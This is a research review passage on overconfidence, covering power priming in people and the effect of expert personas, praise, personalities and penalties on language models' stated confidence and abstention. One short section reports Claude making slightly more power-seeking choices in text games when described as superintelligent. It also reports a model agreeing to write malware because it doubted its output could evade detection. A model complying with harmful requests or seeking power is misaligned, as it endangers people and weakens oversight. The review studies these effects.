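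Körner and colleagues mainly tested whether power increases the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work until they have to explain them. In the first study, the high-power group's ratings of their own understanding fell more after they tried to explain the devices. The second study, with 202 people, found no such effect, although imagining a leading position made participants feel much more powerful than imagining a job application did (4.65 against 2.32 on a seven-point scale).

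### Competition and financial risk

*Closing the gender gap in competitiveness through priming* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and Sutter, 2018) also found that power made decisions about whether to compete look more realistic. Groups of two men and two women added two-digit numbers for two minutes at a time. After two practice rounds with different payments, participants chose how to be paid for the last round. They could take €1 for each correct sum, or €2 for each if they beat the other three members' earlier scores and nothing otherwise.

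| Writing task | Men who chose to compete | Women who chose to compete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 13.9% |
| Low power | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| High power | 27.9% | 19.7% |

One in four people wins such a contest, so Balafoutas and colleagues regard an entry rate of about 25% as well calibrated. After the high-power prime, neither the men's nor the women's rate differed significantly from 25%. Performance at adding numbers did not differ between the groups. Fewer men entered the contest after recalling power, the opposite of what we would expect if the prime simply inflated confidence.

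The fall among men and the rise among women were not significant when tested separately (p = .12 and p = .36). Only the change in the gap between them was. The group without a prime did no writing, so the act of writing may also have affected entry. An entry rate of 25% also doesn't show whether the right people entered, because a group could reach it even if its best members stayed out and its worst members competed. With prizes of €2 and €1, entering pays on average only for someone with a better than even chance of winning.

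Balafoutas and colleagues also gave participants a simple investment game. Men who had recalled having power put slightly less into the risky option than men who had done no writing (8.63 units against 9.57), though this difference could well be due to chance (p = .094).

Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022) found the opposite in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*. In an experiment with 388 people, those in a state of power invested more and chose riskier gambles than the control group or those who lacked power. They were also more optimistic, but they did not see the choices as less risky. Participants' choices earned them points they could exchange for products, so the decisions had real but modest consequences.

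In the gambling task, participants knew the chance of every outcome, so a bolder choice reflected more willingness to take risks or more optimism about luck, not overconfidence about an answer. A power prime could therefore make a person more willing to gamble without making them less calibrated about their own knowledge.

Feeling knowledgeable can also affect risk-taking. Hadar, Sood and Fox (2013) manipulated how knowledgeable people felt about finance without changing what they knew. Those who felt more knowledgeable were more willing to pursue risky investments. This manipulation is closer to telling someone "you are an expert" than asking them to remember being in charge, because it changes how people see their own ability in the subject they are deciding about.

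### How well power priming has held up

Few studies have directly tested whether the effect of power recall on overconfidence replicates, so it has to be judged from related work. The evidence on priming in general is mixed. *Priming Behavior*, a meta-analysis by Dai (2023), found a moderate effect on behaviour that remained after several adjustments for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But such adjustments depend on assumptions about which results are missing. Studies in which many laboratories agree on a method beforehand and publish whatever they find mostly avoid this problem.

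*Registered Replication Report* (McCarthy, 2018) describes a test of this kind. Participants worked with sentences, either 80% or 20% of them hostile, and then judged a character who behaved ambiguously. Those who had seen more hostile sentences rated the character 0.08 scale points more hostile, which is too small a difference to matter in practice. On a second measure, the difference was the same size but in the opposite direction.

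A defender of power research can reply that hostile sentences are a subtle cue and subliminal cues are even subtler. Recalling a personal experience for several minutes or taking charge of other people is a much stronger intervention. Körner and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their scrambled-sentence task, the high-power group felt no more powerful than the low-power group (4.46 against 4.57), but their flat-sharing scenario created a clear difference (4.80 against 3.54). Failures of subtle priming are therefore weak evidence against the recall task or assigned roles.

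Research on power has also produced mixed results. Experiments with 603 participants found little or no effect of power on motor skill, including golf, where earlier work had found an improvement. *Social and Personal Power* reports no effect of power on people's readiness to act towards goals compared with a control group, and attributes this to a change in the instructions. Annika Scholl notes contradictory findings on several outcomes, with power predicting less compassion in one study and more sensitivity to other people's feelings in another. She concludes that researchers should not assume power has the same effect in all conditions.

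Lammers and colleagues propose that the recall task works only when the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to think of a time when they had power may conclude that they don't have much. In their first experiment, with 97 people, recalling power made those who found the memory easy to retrieve feel more confident, but had no effect on those who found it harder. In two further experiments, on disobedience and on willingness to break the speed limit, recalling power had no significant effect overall, but it did have an effect on people who found recall easy.

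If they are right, a replication could fail because its participants had few experiences of power to recall. But the same explanation could be used to defend a weak effect against almost any failed replication, since the participants might have found recall difficult. Participants in the first three experiments also reported ease of recall after the main measure, and people with more power in their lives may recall it more easily. The fourth experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to recall either two episodes or eight.

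| Episodes to recall | Confidence after recalling high power | Confidence after recalling low power |
|---|---|---|
| Two (easy) | 5.26 | 4.09 |
| Eight (hard) | 4.76 | 4.62 |

This supports the idea that ease matters. However, Lammers and colleagues asked people how "confident", "certain", "self-assured" and "sure of yourself" they felt on a seven-point scale. They did not ask how likely an answer was to be right, and a rise in general self-assurance may not affect calibration.

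### Real and imaginary stakes

The standard test of whether real money changes people's attitude to risk comes from Holt and Laury (2002). Participants make ten choices between a safer lottery, A, and a riskier one, B. In the basic version, A pays $2.00 or $1.60 and B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same in both lotteries and rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

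| Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A four times and then switches to B. The longer a person waits to switch, the more they dislike risk. The last choice checks attention, because B is then certain to pay more. Sekścińska and colleagues note that researchers using this task have typically had to exclude about 15% of participants, who picked A in the last choice or switched back and forth.

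Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. People became much more cautious when the larger sums were real, but chose much as before when they were hypothetical. People therefore take more risk when large stakes are imagined than when they are real. The finding concerns people's preferences about risk, not their beliefs about the odds, because the lotteries state every probability.

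People also treat some real money as if it mattered less. Thaler and Johnson (1990) found that a recent win can make people more willing to gamble. They called this the house-money effect, after gamblers who feel they are playing with the casino's money. Earlier losses often made people less willing to gamble, though they were attracted to bets that offered a chance to break even.

Greater wealth can justify larger bets, but a win of a few dollars hardly changes a person's total wealth. The house-money effect therefore seems to depend on how people label the money. Someone who thinks of a sum as winnings may risk it more freely than the same sum from their wages, even though losing either amount would reduce their wealth equally.

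Real stakes often do not seem to make people better calibrated. In a review of 74 experiments, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) found that incentives most often had no effect on average performance, although they could help where more effort produced better answers. See and colleagues told about half the participants in their tuition study that the ten most accurate would enter a draw for a $50 gift card. The offer had no significant effect on the results, alone or in combination with power. But the prize rewarded accurate estimates rather than honest statements of confidence, so this was a poor test of whether incentives improve calibration.

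People can lose money by betting on their own knowledge, even when the alternative appears equally attractive. *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* describes experiments by Heath and Tversky (1991) in which people stated their confidence in an answer, then chose between betting on that answer and betting on a random event with the same probability. If someone was 80% confident, the random event had an 80% chance of winning and paid the same amount.

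A well-calibrated person would do equally well with either bet. But people's confidence was higher than their accuracy, so the random event was more likely to win. The more confident they were, the more they preferred to bet on their own answers, and betting on them cost 15% of their expected earnings. Likewise, the prospect of losing money did not stop the men who received no prime in the experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues from entering the paid contest too often. They entered at a rate of 40.3%, when their earlier results suggested 28.3%.

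### Doing what the experiment seems to ask for

Participants may guess what an experiment is about and behave as they think the researchers expect, which psychologists call a demand effect. Sturm and Antonakis (2014), in *Interpersonal Power*, warned that the recall task is prone to demand effects because its instructions mention power explicitly. Someone who has just written about being in charge may rate themselves as confident because they believe powerful people are confident. See and colleagues suggest that people in senior roles in real workplaces may similarly feel obliged to sound confident and avoid asking for advice.

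*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) tested how serious demand effects are by comparing the recall task with a method that gave people actual power without mentioning it. In the second method, one member of a group distributed five lottery tickets among five others, while an observer watched and had no say. The distributor could not keep any tickets and received the same fixed payment as the observer.

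In a preliminary test with 606 people, both methods created large differences in how powerful participants felt. But 44% of those who did the recall task guessed that the study was about power or control, compared with 15% of those in the ticket groups. This gap was not due to the recall task having a stronger effect on people's feelings.

The main experiment had 1,632 participants and measured risk-taking in three ways. One was a questionnaire, where answers did not affect pay. The other two paid participants according to their choices. In one, participants inflated a virtual balloon to earn money and lost what they had earned on it if it burst. The other was a series of lotteries.

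Power had a small but significant effect on self-reported risk-taking and no significant effect on either paid task. Participants always did the balloon task before the questionnaire, so the effect had not worn off by the time they faced real choices. The recall task made participants more likely to guess the hypothesis, as did asking them how powerful they felt before measuring risk. Similarly, replications of research on power posing, in which people adopt an expansive posture, found that the pose made people say they felt more powerful but did not change how much risk they took.

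Lammers and colleagues reply to the demand criticism with their experiment in which people recalled either two or eight episodes. Those who had to recall eight spent more than twice as long on the task and wrote more than twice as much, so the purpose of the study should have been clearer to them. If demand caused the effect, they should have shown it most strongly, but they showed almost none. This makes a simple demand explanation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a more complicated one, because people who became frustrated with the long task may also have been less willing to act as they thought the researchers wanted.

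Some evidence from paid choices does show an effect. Sekścińska and colleagues found riskier decisions even with rewards at stake, although their experiment was about a quarter the size of Khademi and colleagues'. Fast and colleagues' participants lost money on their bets, so anyone who bet more to please the researchers lost more. Khademi and colleagues measured willingness to take risks, not certainty about factual answers, so their null results do not directly contradict the findings on overconfidence. A stronger test would give people real power without mentioning it, then pay them under a rule that rewards honest probabilities.

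## Experiments on stated confidence: expertise, praise and claims of superior ability

People who recalled having power became surer of estimates they had already made, so confidence can rise without any change in the answers. Language models allow a cleaner test of this, because a researcher can ask the same question thousands of times, with and without "You are an expert", and compare both stated confidence and accuracy. Few experiments do this, because most studies of expert personas record only accuracy, and studies that record confidence often change other things besides the self-description. Even with a plain prompt, stated confidence differs from accuracy by an amount that depends on the model and the questions.

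### Confidence under a plain prompt

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models without any persona, following a preregistered plan. The models answered trivia, science, reading and logic questions, and judged whether other answers were true or hallucinated. On average, they were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

The gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy depended on how hard the questions were. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, the models were overconfident. On science and reading questions, which were easy for them, every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident.

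These question sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies only difficulty. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables provide the real probability. On average, the models were overconfident with a margin of one year (34.2% confidence against a real probability of 9.6%) and underconfident with a margin of 20 years (80.5% against 92.0%).

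Models that reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard–easy coefficient | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The hard–easy coefficient measures how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. For a model whose guesses are close to the best possible, a coefficient of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. Its confidence averaged about 80% and hardly changed from question to question.

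A small, uniform rise in confidence under a flattering description could therefore improve average calibration on the easy questions and worsen it on the logic problems. The effect may also depend on the type of model, because the prompt's wording can influence confidence more when confidence barely changes with the question.

The confidence figures may be slightly too high. Michael and colleagues left out 54 responses in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86.

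Greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 frontier models using the Brier score and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models were reasonably accurate but had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random baseline. An expert prompt could therefore improve a model's answers without making the model's confidence more trustworthy.

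A model can be well calibrated without assessing its own answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score based only on the difficulty of the question. It had an expected calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. They also tested ten confidence-estimation methods on 11 models, and most of these methods gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings.

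### Personas with more and less expertise

Xu and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o without a persona was overconfident on hard questions, also tested whether personas change confidence. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet physics, chemistry and biology questions at three levels. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the expert questions from GPQA, which was written by people who have or are studying for PhDs.

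The model answered ten questions in one prompt and, in another, estimated how many of them it could get right. Separating the two tasks can itself change confidence a great deal. On 100 short factual questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's average confidence was 87% when it gave each answer and its confidence together, and 25% when it only estimated its score. Its accuracy was 31% in the first case and 36% in the second.

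Xu and colleagues then asked for answers and estimates for an "expert" in the subject, a "layman" and a "randomly chosen person". They summarised the results in an overplacement score:

score = (confidence for persona − accuracy as persona) − (confidence for itself − its own accuracy)

Suppose a model expects 7 right answers out of 10 for itself and gets 6, so it overestimates by 1. It expects 9 for an expert and gets 6 when playing one, so it overestimates by 3. Subtracting the model's own overestimate gives the expert a score of 3 − 1 = +2. If it expects 3 for a layman and again gets 6, it underestimates by 3, and the layman's score is −3 − 1 = −4.

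In this formula, a positive score means that the model overrates the persona relative to itself. The sign is reversed in research on people, where Moore and Healy's overplacement is positive when people overrate themselves relative to others.

All three models had positive scores with the expert persona and negative scores with the layman persona. With the randomly chosen person, Llama 3 and GPT-4o had negative scores, while Claude 3's was closer to zero. Accuracy stayed much the same across personas, so nearly all of the difference in scores came from confidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that expert personas can easily inflate a model's confidence.

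The wording of the prompts makes that conclusion less secure. The prompt used to collect answers addressed the model directly, as in "You are a layman". The prompt used to collect confidence described a third person called A, gave A's level of expertise and asked how many questions A could answer. A high estimate for an expert may therefore be a sensible judgment about human experts. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of these questions, people with PhDs in the relevant field get 65% right and skilled non-experts with web access get 34%. A model is right to expect more from a human expert than from a layman, but it looks miscalibrated here because the formula compares its estimate for A with its own accuracy while playing the part.

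The request for confidence also changed between conditions, from "you" to "A". Xia and colleagues measured the effect of such changes by rewording prompts without altering their meaning. Stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.014 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.087 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models may also judge an answer differently when the prompt presents it as their own. A later section covers this ownership bias.

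Xu and colleagues' demographic personas are closer to self-descriptions, because the prompts addressed the model as "you" throughout. The prompts assigned it a race, a gender and an age group, none of which is evidence of how well a model knows physics. Llama 3 and Claude 3 underestimated their scores under all of these personas, more so as women than as men or non-binary people, and more so as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as those in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly varied. The paper is inconsistent about race. Its introduction describes Asian personas as the most confident, but in its results Llama 3 underestimated itself more when given an Asian persona.

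The differences between these personas are better evidence of a persona's effect than the general underconfidence is, because asking for an estimate without answers can itself make a model underconfident on easy questions, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Their three main models date from the first half of 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The LifeEval results suggest that newer models' confidence may depend more on the question, so a persona might affect it less.

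### Whether expert personas improve the answers

Higher confidence under an expert persona would be reasonable if the persona also made the answers more accurate. Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether personas improve accuracy, but did not measure confidence. They used six models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. The personas included world-class experts in various fields, a layperson, a young child and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

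No expert persona reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The only significant gain, of 9.8 percentage points, came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas produced no significant gain in five of the six models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the engineering expert persona raised accuracy by 8.9 points and four other expert personas raised it modestly. With six models, two tests and many personas, there were dozens of comparisons, so chance alone could have produced some of the significant results.

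Telling the model it was an expert in a question's subject did not generally improve its answers. When told it was a physics expert, it did no better on physics questions than under the standard prompt.

Personas with little knowledge did more harm. All three reduced o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the four-year-old persona also reduced GPT-4o's. This fits the role-play explanation, in which playing an ignorant character can lower a model's accuracy, but playing an expert cannot give it knowledge it lacks.

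Expert personas sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer less often. When the prompt described it as an expert in an unrelated field, such as economics for a physics question, it refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, or 42%. The refusals typically cited a lack of relevant expertise. Although "world-class expert" is flattering, it increased abstention here because it also implied a lack of knowledge in other fields. In a study that counted refusals as wrong answers, an effect like this could easily look like a loss of knowledge.

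The comparison has an important weakness as a test of flattery, because the standard system prompt already included a compliment: "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly". Basil and colleagues therefore compared a specific compliment with a general one. Their results would not show any effect on accuracy that the two compliments shared.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, compared expert personas with no persona in six open models. They also did not measure confidence. Overall accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B had to find the chance that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although the only one is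 a pair of ones.

Hu and colleagues suggest that persona text puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of recalling facts. The losses were larger in models whose training put more emphasis on following system prompts, which gives some support to this explanation, but the experiment did not test the mechanism directly.

Both studies found that expert personas do not generally make factual answers better. Their results differ on whether the personas make answers worse, and several differences between the studies could explain this. Hu and colleagues used open models, some with only about 7 billion parameters, and a baseline without any compliment. Basil and colleagues used commercial models and harder questions.

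If an expert persona lowers a model's accuracy, the model can become overconfident without becoming more confident. Suppose a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 71.6%. If the persona lowers accuracy to 68.0% and confidence stays the same, the model is overconfident by 3.6 points.

Expert personas did improve performance on some tasks that depend on style and format. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model marks out of ten, Hu and colleagues found gains in five of eight categories. Scores rose by 0.60 points in science and engineering but fell by 0.65 in coding. They attribute the science and engineering gain to a more structured format, which the judging model preferred, and not to added knowledge.

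In models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, every persona raised scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not its expertise was relevant. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured text before the question may lead these models to reason more. If only personas with relevant expertise had been tested, the improvement would have looked like an effect of expertise.

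An answer can also sound more expert without sounding more certain. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that expert roles made answers longer and more cautious, with more technical terms, but not proportionally more informative. Readers may trust such an answer more despite its extra hedges. Measuring the model's stated confidence therefore requires asking it for a probability, not judging its tone or counting hedges.

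### Praise and criticism

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of flattery, reported in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They asked models for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and compared the score with the token probability of the chosen answer. Under ordinary prompts, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135 across models and tasks.

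They then placed different sentences before the task, using three small open models and eight classification tasks. There were three kinds, each with three versions:

- Praise, such as "You are a genius. You are very reliable at solving this task."
- Criticism, such as "Your last answer was full of mistakes".
- Irrelevant remarks, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy."

All three kinds raised stated confidence, with praise raising it most. But all three also weakened the link between stated confidence and token probability.

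The rise in confidence after criticism is hard to explain if the models treated these sentences as evidence about their ability, because criticism should then have made them less confident. The rise after the remark about the toaster suggests that part of the effect comes from having any extra sentence in the prompt. Only the additional rise after praise, beyond the rise after irrelevant remarks, can be due to what the praise says. If "You are a genius" had been compared only with no sentence at all, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of flattery.

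The weaker correlation with token probability suggests that the sentences did more than add a constant to every score, because adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. One possible cause is the scale's upper limit of 10. If praise adds two points, an answer rated 7 becomes a 9, but answers rated 8 and 9 both become 10. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that confidence scores bunched in a narrow range carry little information about individual answers.

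Asking the models to make their stated confidence reflect their final-layer probabilities did not significantly improve the match between the two. But token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so a weaker match does not prove that calibration got worse. The sentences are also more like a user's remarks than a developer's description of the model, and some refer to earlier answers that the model never gave.

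Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) mainly measured performance in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*. They wrote 18 short prompts in three styles. Encouraging prompts praised the model or cheered it on, provocative ones challenged it to prove itself, and critical ones expressed anger or disappointment. They added these prompts to 23 tasks and tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all old models. The table shows average accuracy on nine difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

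| Model | Original prompt | Encouraging | Provocative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 60.0% | 58.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| Vicuna | 22.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

All three styles raise these averages, but a few tasks account for much of the improvement. GPT-3.5's accuracy at tracking seven shuffled objects rose from 20.4% to between 33.4% and 41.0%, depending on the style. Without that task, GPT-3.5's average accuracy rises by 2.2 points with encouragement and 0.1 with criticism, and falls by 0.6 with provocation. For Llama 2, two of the nine tasks account for about 90% of the gain from encouragement.

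The experiment also had no neutral sentence for comparison. Praise, challenges and anger all improved the averages by similar amounts, as we would expect if much of the benefit came from adding any short sentence to the prompt. What the added sentence says could still matter in some cases. For example, a challenge about being the best assistant often led GPT-3.5 to ignore the words in an easy task and assert its superiority instead.

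Chen and colleagues collected one measure related to confidence, a score for ChatGPT's self-efficacy, or belief in its ability to do the tasks. Encouragement raised the score fairly steadily, while the effects of provocation and criticism varied from prompt to prompt. One critical prompt and two provocative ones lowered the score at every level of difficulty.

Chen and colleagues measured general self-assurance, which, as in the experiments on power, is different from confidence in a particular answer. They also used different models from Zhang and colleagues. These differences may explain why their result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that criticism raised stated confidence. We can infer little about calibration from Chen and colleagues' results because they did not compare self-efficacy with the accuracy of individual answers.

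In a small exploratory test, the system prompt described Claude 3.5 Sonnet as superintelligent and better than the best human experts in every field. The model played 30 text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals and record unethical and power-seeking choices. It played each game only once per prompt. It made slightly more of these choices with this description, but the difference was not statistically significant.

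In a test of 400 harmful requests, the same kind of description made Claude more likely to refuse. One possible reason is that a more capable system would do more damage by complying. In one case, the model without the description complied because it reasoned that it could not write malware good enough to evade detection. This example was hand-picked from about four days' work, so it only suggests an explanation. The test did not measure Claude's confidence or the accuracy of its answers.

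### Personalities

A prompt can also describe a model's temperament without mentioning its ability. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts using the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They wrote prompts for a high and a low level of each trait and compared these ten prompts with one that described no personality. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rated how relevant documents were to search queries from 0 to 3 and gave their confidence in each rating from 0 to 100.

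The researchers looked separately at confidence in wrong judgments, where it should be low, and in right ones, where it should be high. Highly neurotic personas were less overconfident when wrong but also tended to be less confident when right, as would happen if the prompt lowered every score. Highly conscientious personas were suitably confident when right but remained too confident when wrong. Personas with low conscientiousness best balanced low confidence when wrong with high confidence when right. The stereotype of a personality is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect on calibration, since we might expect a careful assessor to be better calibrated than a careless one.

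Personality also changed the models' relevance judgments. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Low agreeableness raised DeepSeek-V3's kappa from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection of documents, and high neuroticism raised Llama 3 8B's from 0.064 to 0.139 on another. Because the judgments changed, better calibration could come from better judgments, more suitable confidence or both. Human judgments of relevance also vary, so disagreement with the raters is not always an error.

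The researchers then trained a classifier on the ratings and confidence scores from all eleven prompts. It predicted human ratings on a new collection better than the best single personality, and removing the confidence scores made its predictions worse. This suggests that the confidence scores contained information that the ratings did not. Some of the benefit may have come simply from combining several noisy scores, and repeated samples from a single prompt could provide the same benefit.

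### Asking outright for caution or confidence

*SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far direct instructions can change a model's stated confidence without making any claim about the model. The study used five versions of a prompt, ranging from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious version told the model to "assign low confidence to most of your answers". The study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on seven sets of questions.

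Confidence generally moved in the requested direction, which may show only that the models followed the instruction. But the cautious prompt sometimes made the confidence scores more useful. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5 under the plain prompt gave 100% confidence to answers that were right only about half the time. Under the very cautious prompt, answers with 100% confidence were right about 90% of the time, and those with 10% confidence about 10% of the time. AUROC rose by 29%, so the scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, in addition to being lower on average.

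Lowering every score by the same amount could not have done this. Under the plain prompt, scores were bunched at the top of the scale and could not separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC on this task was 50.3%, almost exactly chance. The cautious instruction moved many scores away from the top and let them differ.

The main results in *SteerConf* come from combining all five prompts:

combined confidence = average confidence × share of answers that agree × consistency of confidence

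Consistency is 1 / (1 + s/m), where m is the average of the five confidence scores and s is their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of its five answers agree. The average is 0.8, the standard deviation is about 0.18 and the consistency is about 0.82. Combined confidence is the product of the agreement rate (0.8), the average score (0.8) and the consistency (0.82), or about 0.52.

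Neither multiplier can exceed 1, so the combined score is never higher than the average. This helps when a model is overconfident, but it could make an underconfident model's calibration worse. On business ethics questions, combining the prompts raised Llama 3's ECE from 15.0% to 26.5%, though most of the other results improved. The table gives average ECE with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

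| Model | Plain prompt | Five prompts combined | Plain prompt with reasoning | Five prompts combined with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.8% | 20.7% | 29.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.2% | 10.7% | 7.2% |

For GPT-4, reasoning alone reduced ECE more than combining the five prompts did, but it did not always make confidence a better guide to which answers were right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reasoning cut GPT-4's ECE from 53.5% to 6.5%, while AUROC stayed near chance, moving from 52.0% to 52.1%. Most likely, GPT-4 was highly confident in almost every answer with or without reasoning, and reasoning made more of those answers right. Combining the five prompts with reasoning raised AUROC to 86.0%.

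## Experiments on answering or abstaining when errors have a price

A flattering description could raise a model's stated confidence without changing its behavior. The higher confidence becomes a practical problem if the model acts on it, and declining to answer is one of the simplest actions to test. Most experiments on abstention penalize wrong answers or set a minimum confidence for answering, then count how often the model abstains. Hardly any vary the description of the model itself, but they show how strongly models respond to stated penalties and how easily other features of a prompt change abstention.

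### Stating a penalty

Wang and colleagues built a test called RiskEval to measure whether models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. In the system prompt, they set the score at 1 point for a right answer, −λ points for a wrong one and 0 for "ABSTAIN", then asked for the model's best answer and its confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Under the threshold rule, a model should answer if its confidence is at least 9% when λ is 0.1, but only if it is at least 99% when λ is 100.

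Ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions. They answered almost every question, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But they failed to use that confidence to decide when to abstain.

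The table gives results for HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are average points divided by 1 + λ, so that the largest penalties don't dominate the average. The last column shows what each model would have scored if the researchers had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence instead of letting it choose whether to answer.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the rule | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
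|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 40.3% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 25.6% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 19.2% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

GPT-5 nano was only 51% confident on average, yet it mostly answered even at penalties where answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Applying the rule raised the scores of all ten models on HLE. This is weak evidence that their confidence was informative, because abstaining on every question would have scored 0, and none of the ten reached 0 even with the rule. Qwen3-Next-Thinking stated 94% confidence on average, so it still answered often under the rule and scored −0.369.

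On the easier GPQA Diamond questions, the rule raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from −0.063 to +0.007 at the same penalties, barely better than never answering. On GSM8K, where GPT-5 nano was underconfident, the rule slightly lowered its average score over all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low, but abstention barely changed. They attribute this to a deep tendency to answer that simple prompting cannot easily override. But their wording may have contributed, because even the version with the extra instruction asked for "your best answer", which a model could take as a request to answer. Every version also began with "You are a careful expert test-taker", so the experiment could not show whether that self-description made the models readier to answer.

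### Stating a threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind found that several models often abstain and that confidence largely determines when they do. They turned 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions, which the models first answered without being allowed to abstain. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option, using separate questions to rescale the probabilities to match accuracy.

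They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned that some might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, although it had not been given a threshold.

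To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by adding a chosen direction to its internal activations. They computed the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions where that preference was weak. The strongest push towards confidence cut abstention to 7.0%, and the strongest push the other way raised it to 66.5%. Greater confidence also slightly lowered the accuracy of its answers, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

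If a flattering description raised the same internal confidence, we would expect it to reduce abstention similarly. But the researchers built the direction from a comparison with the abstention option, so it may represent a general readiness to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer.

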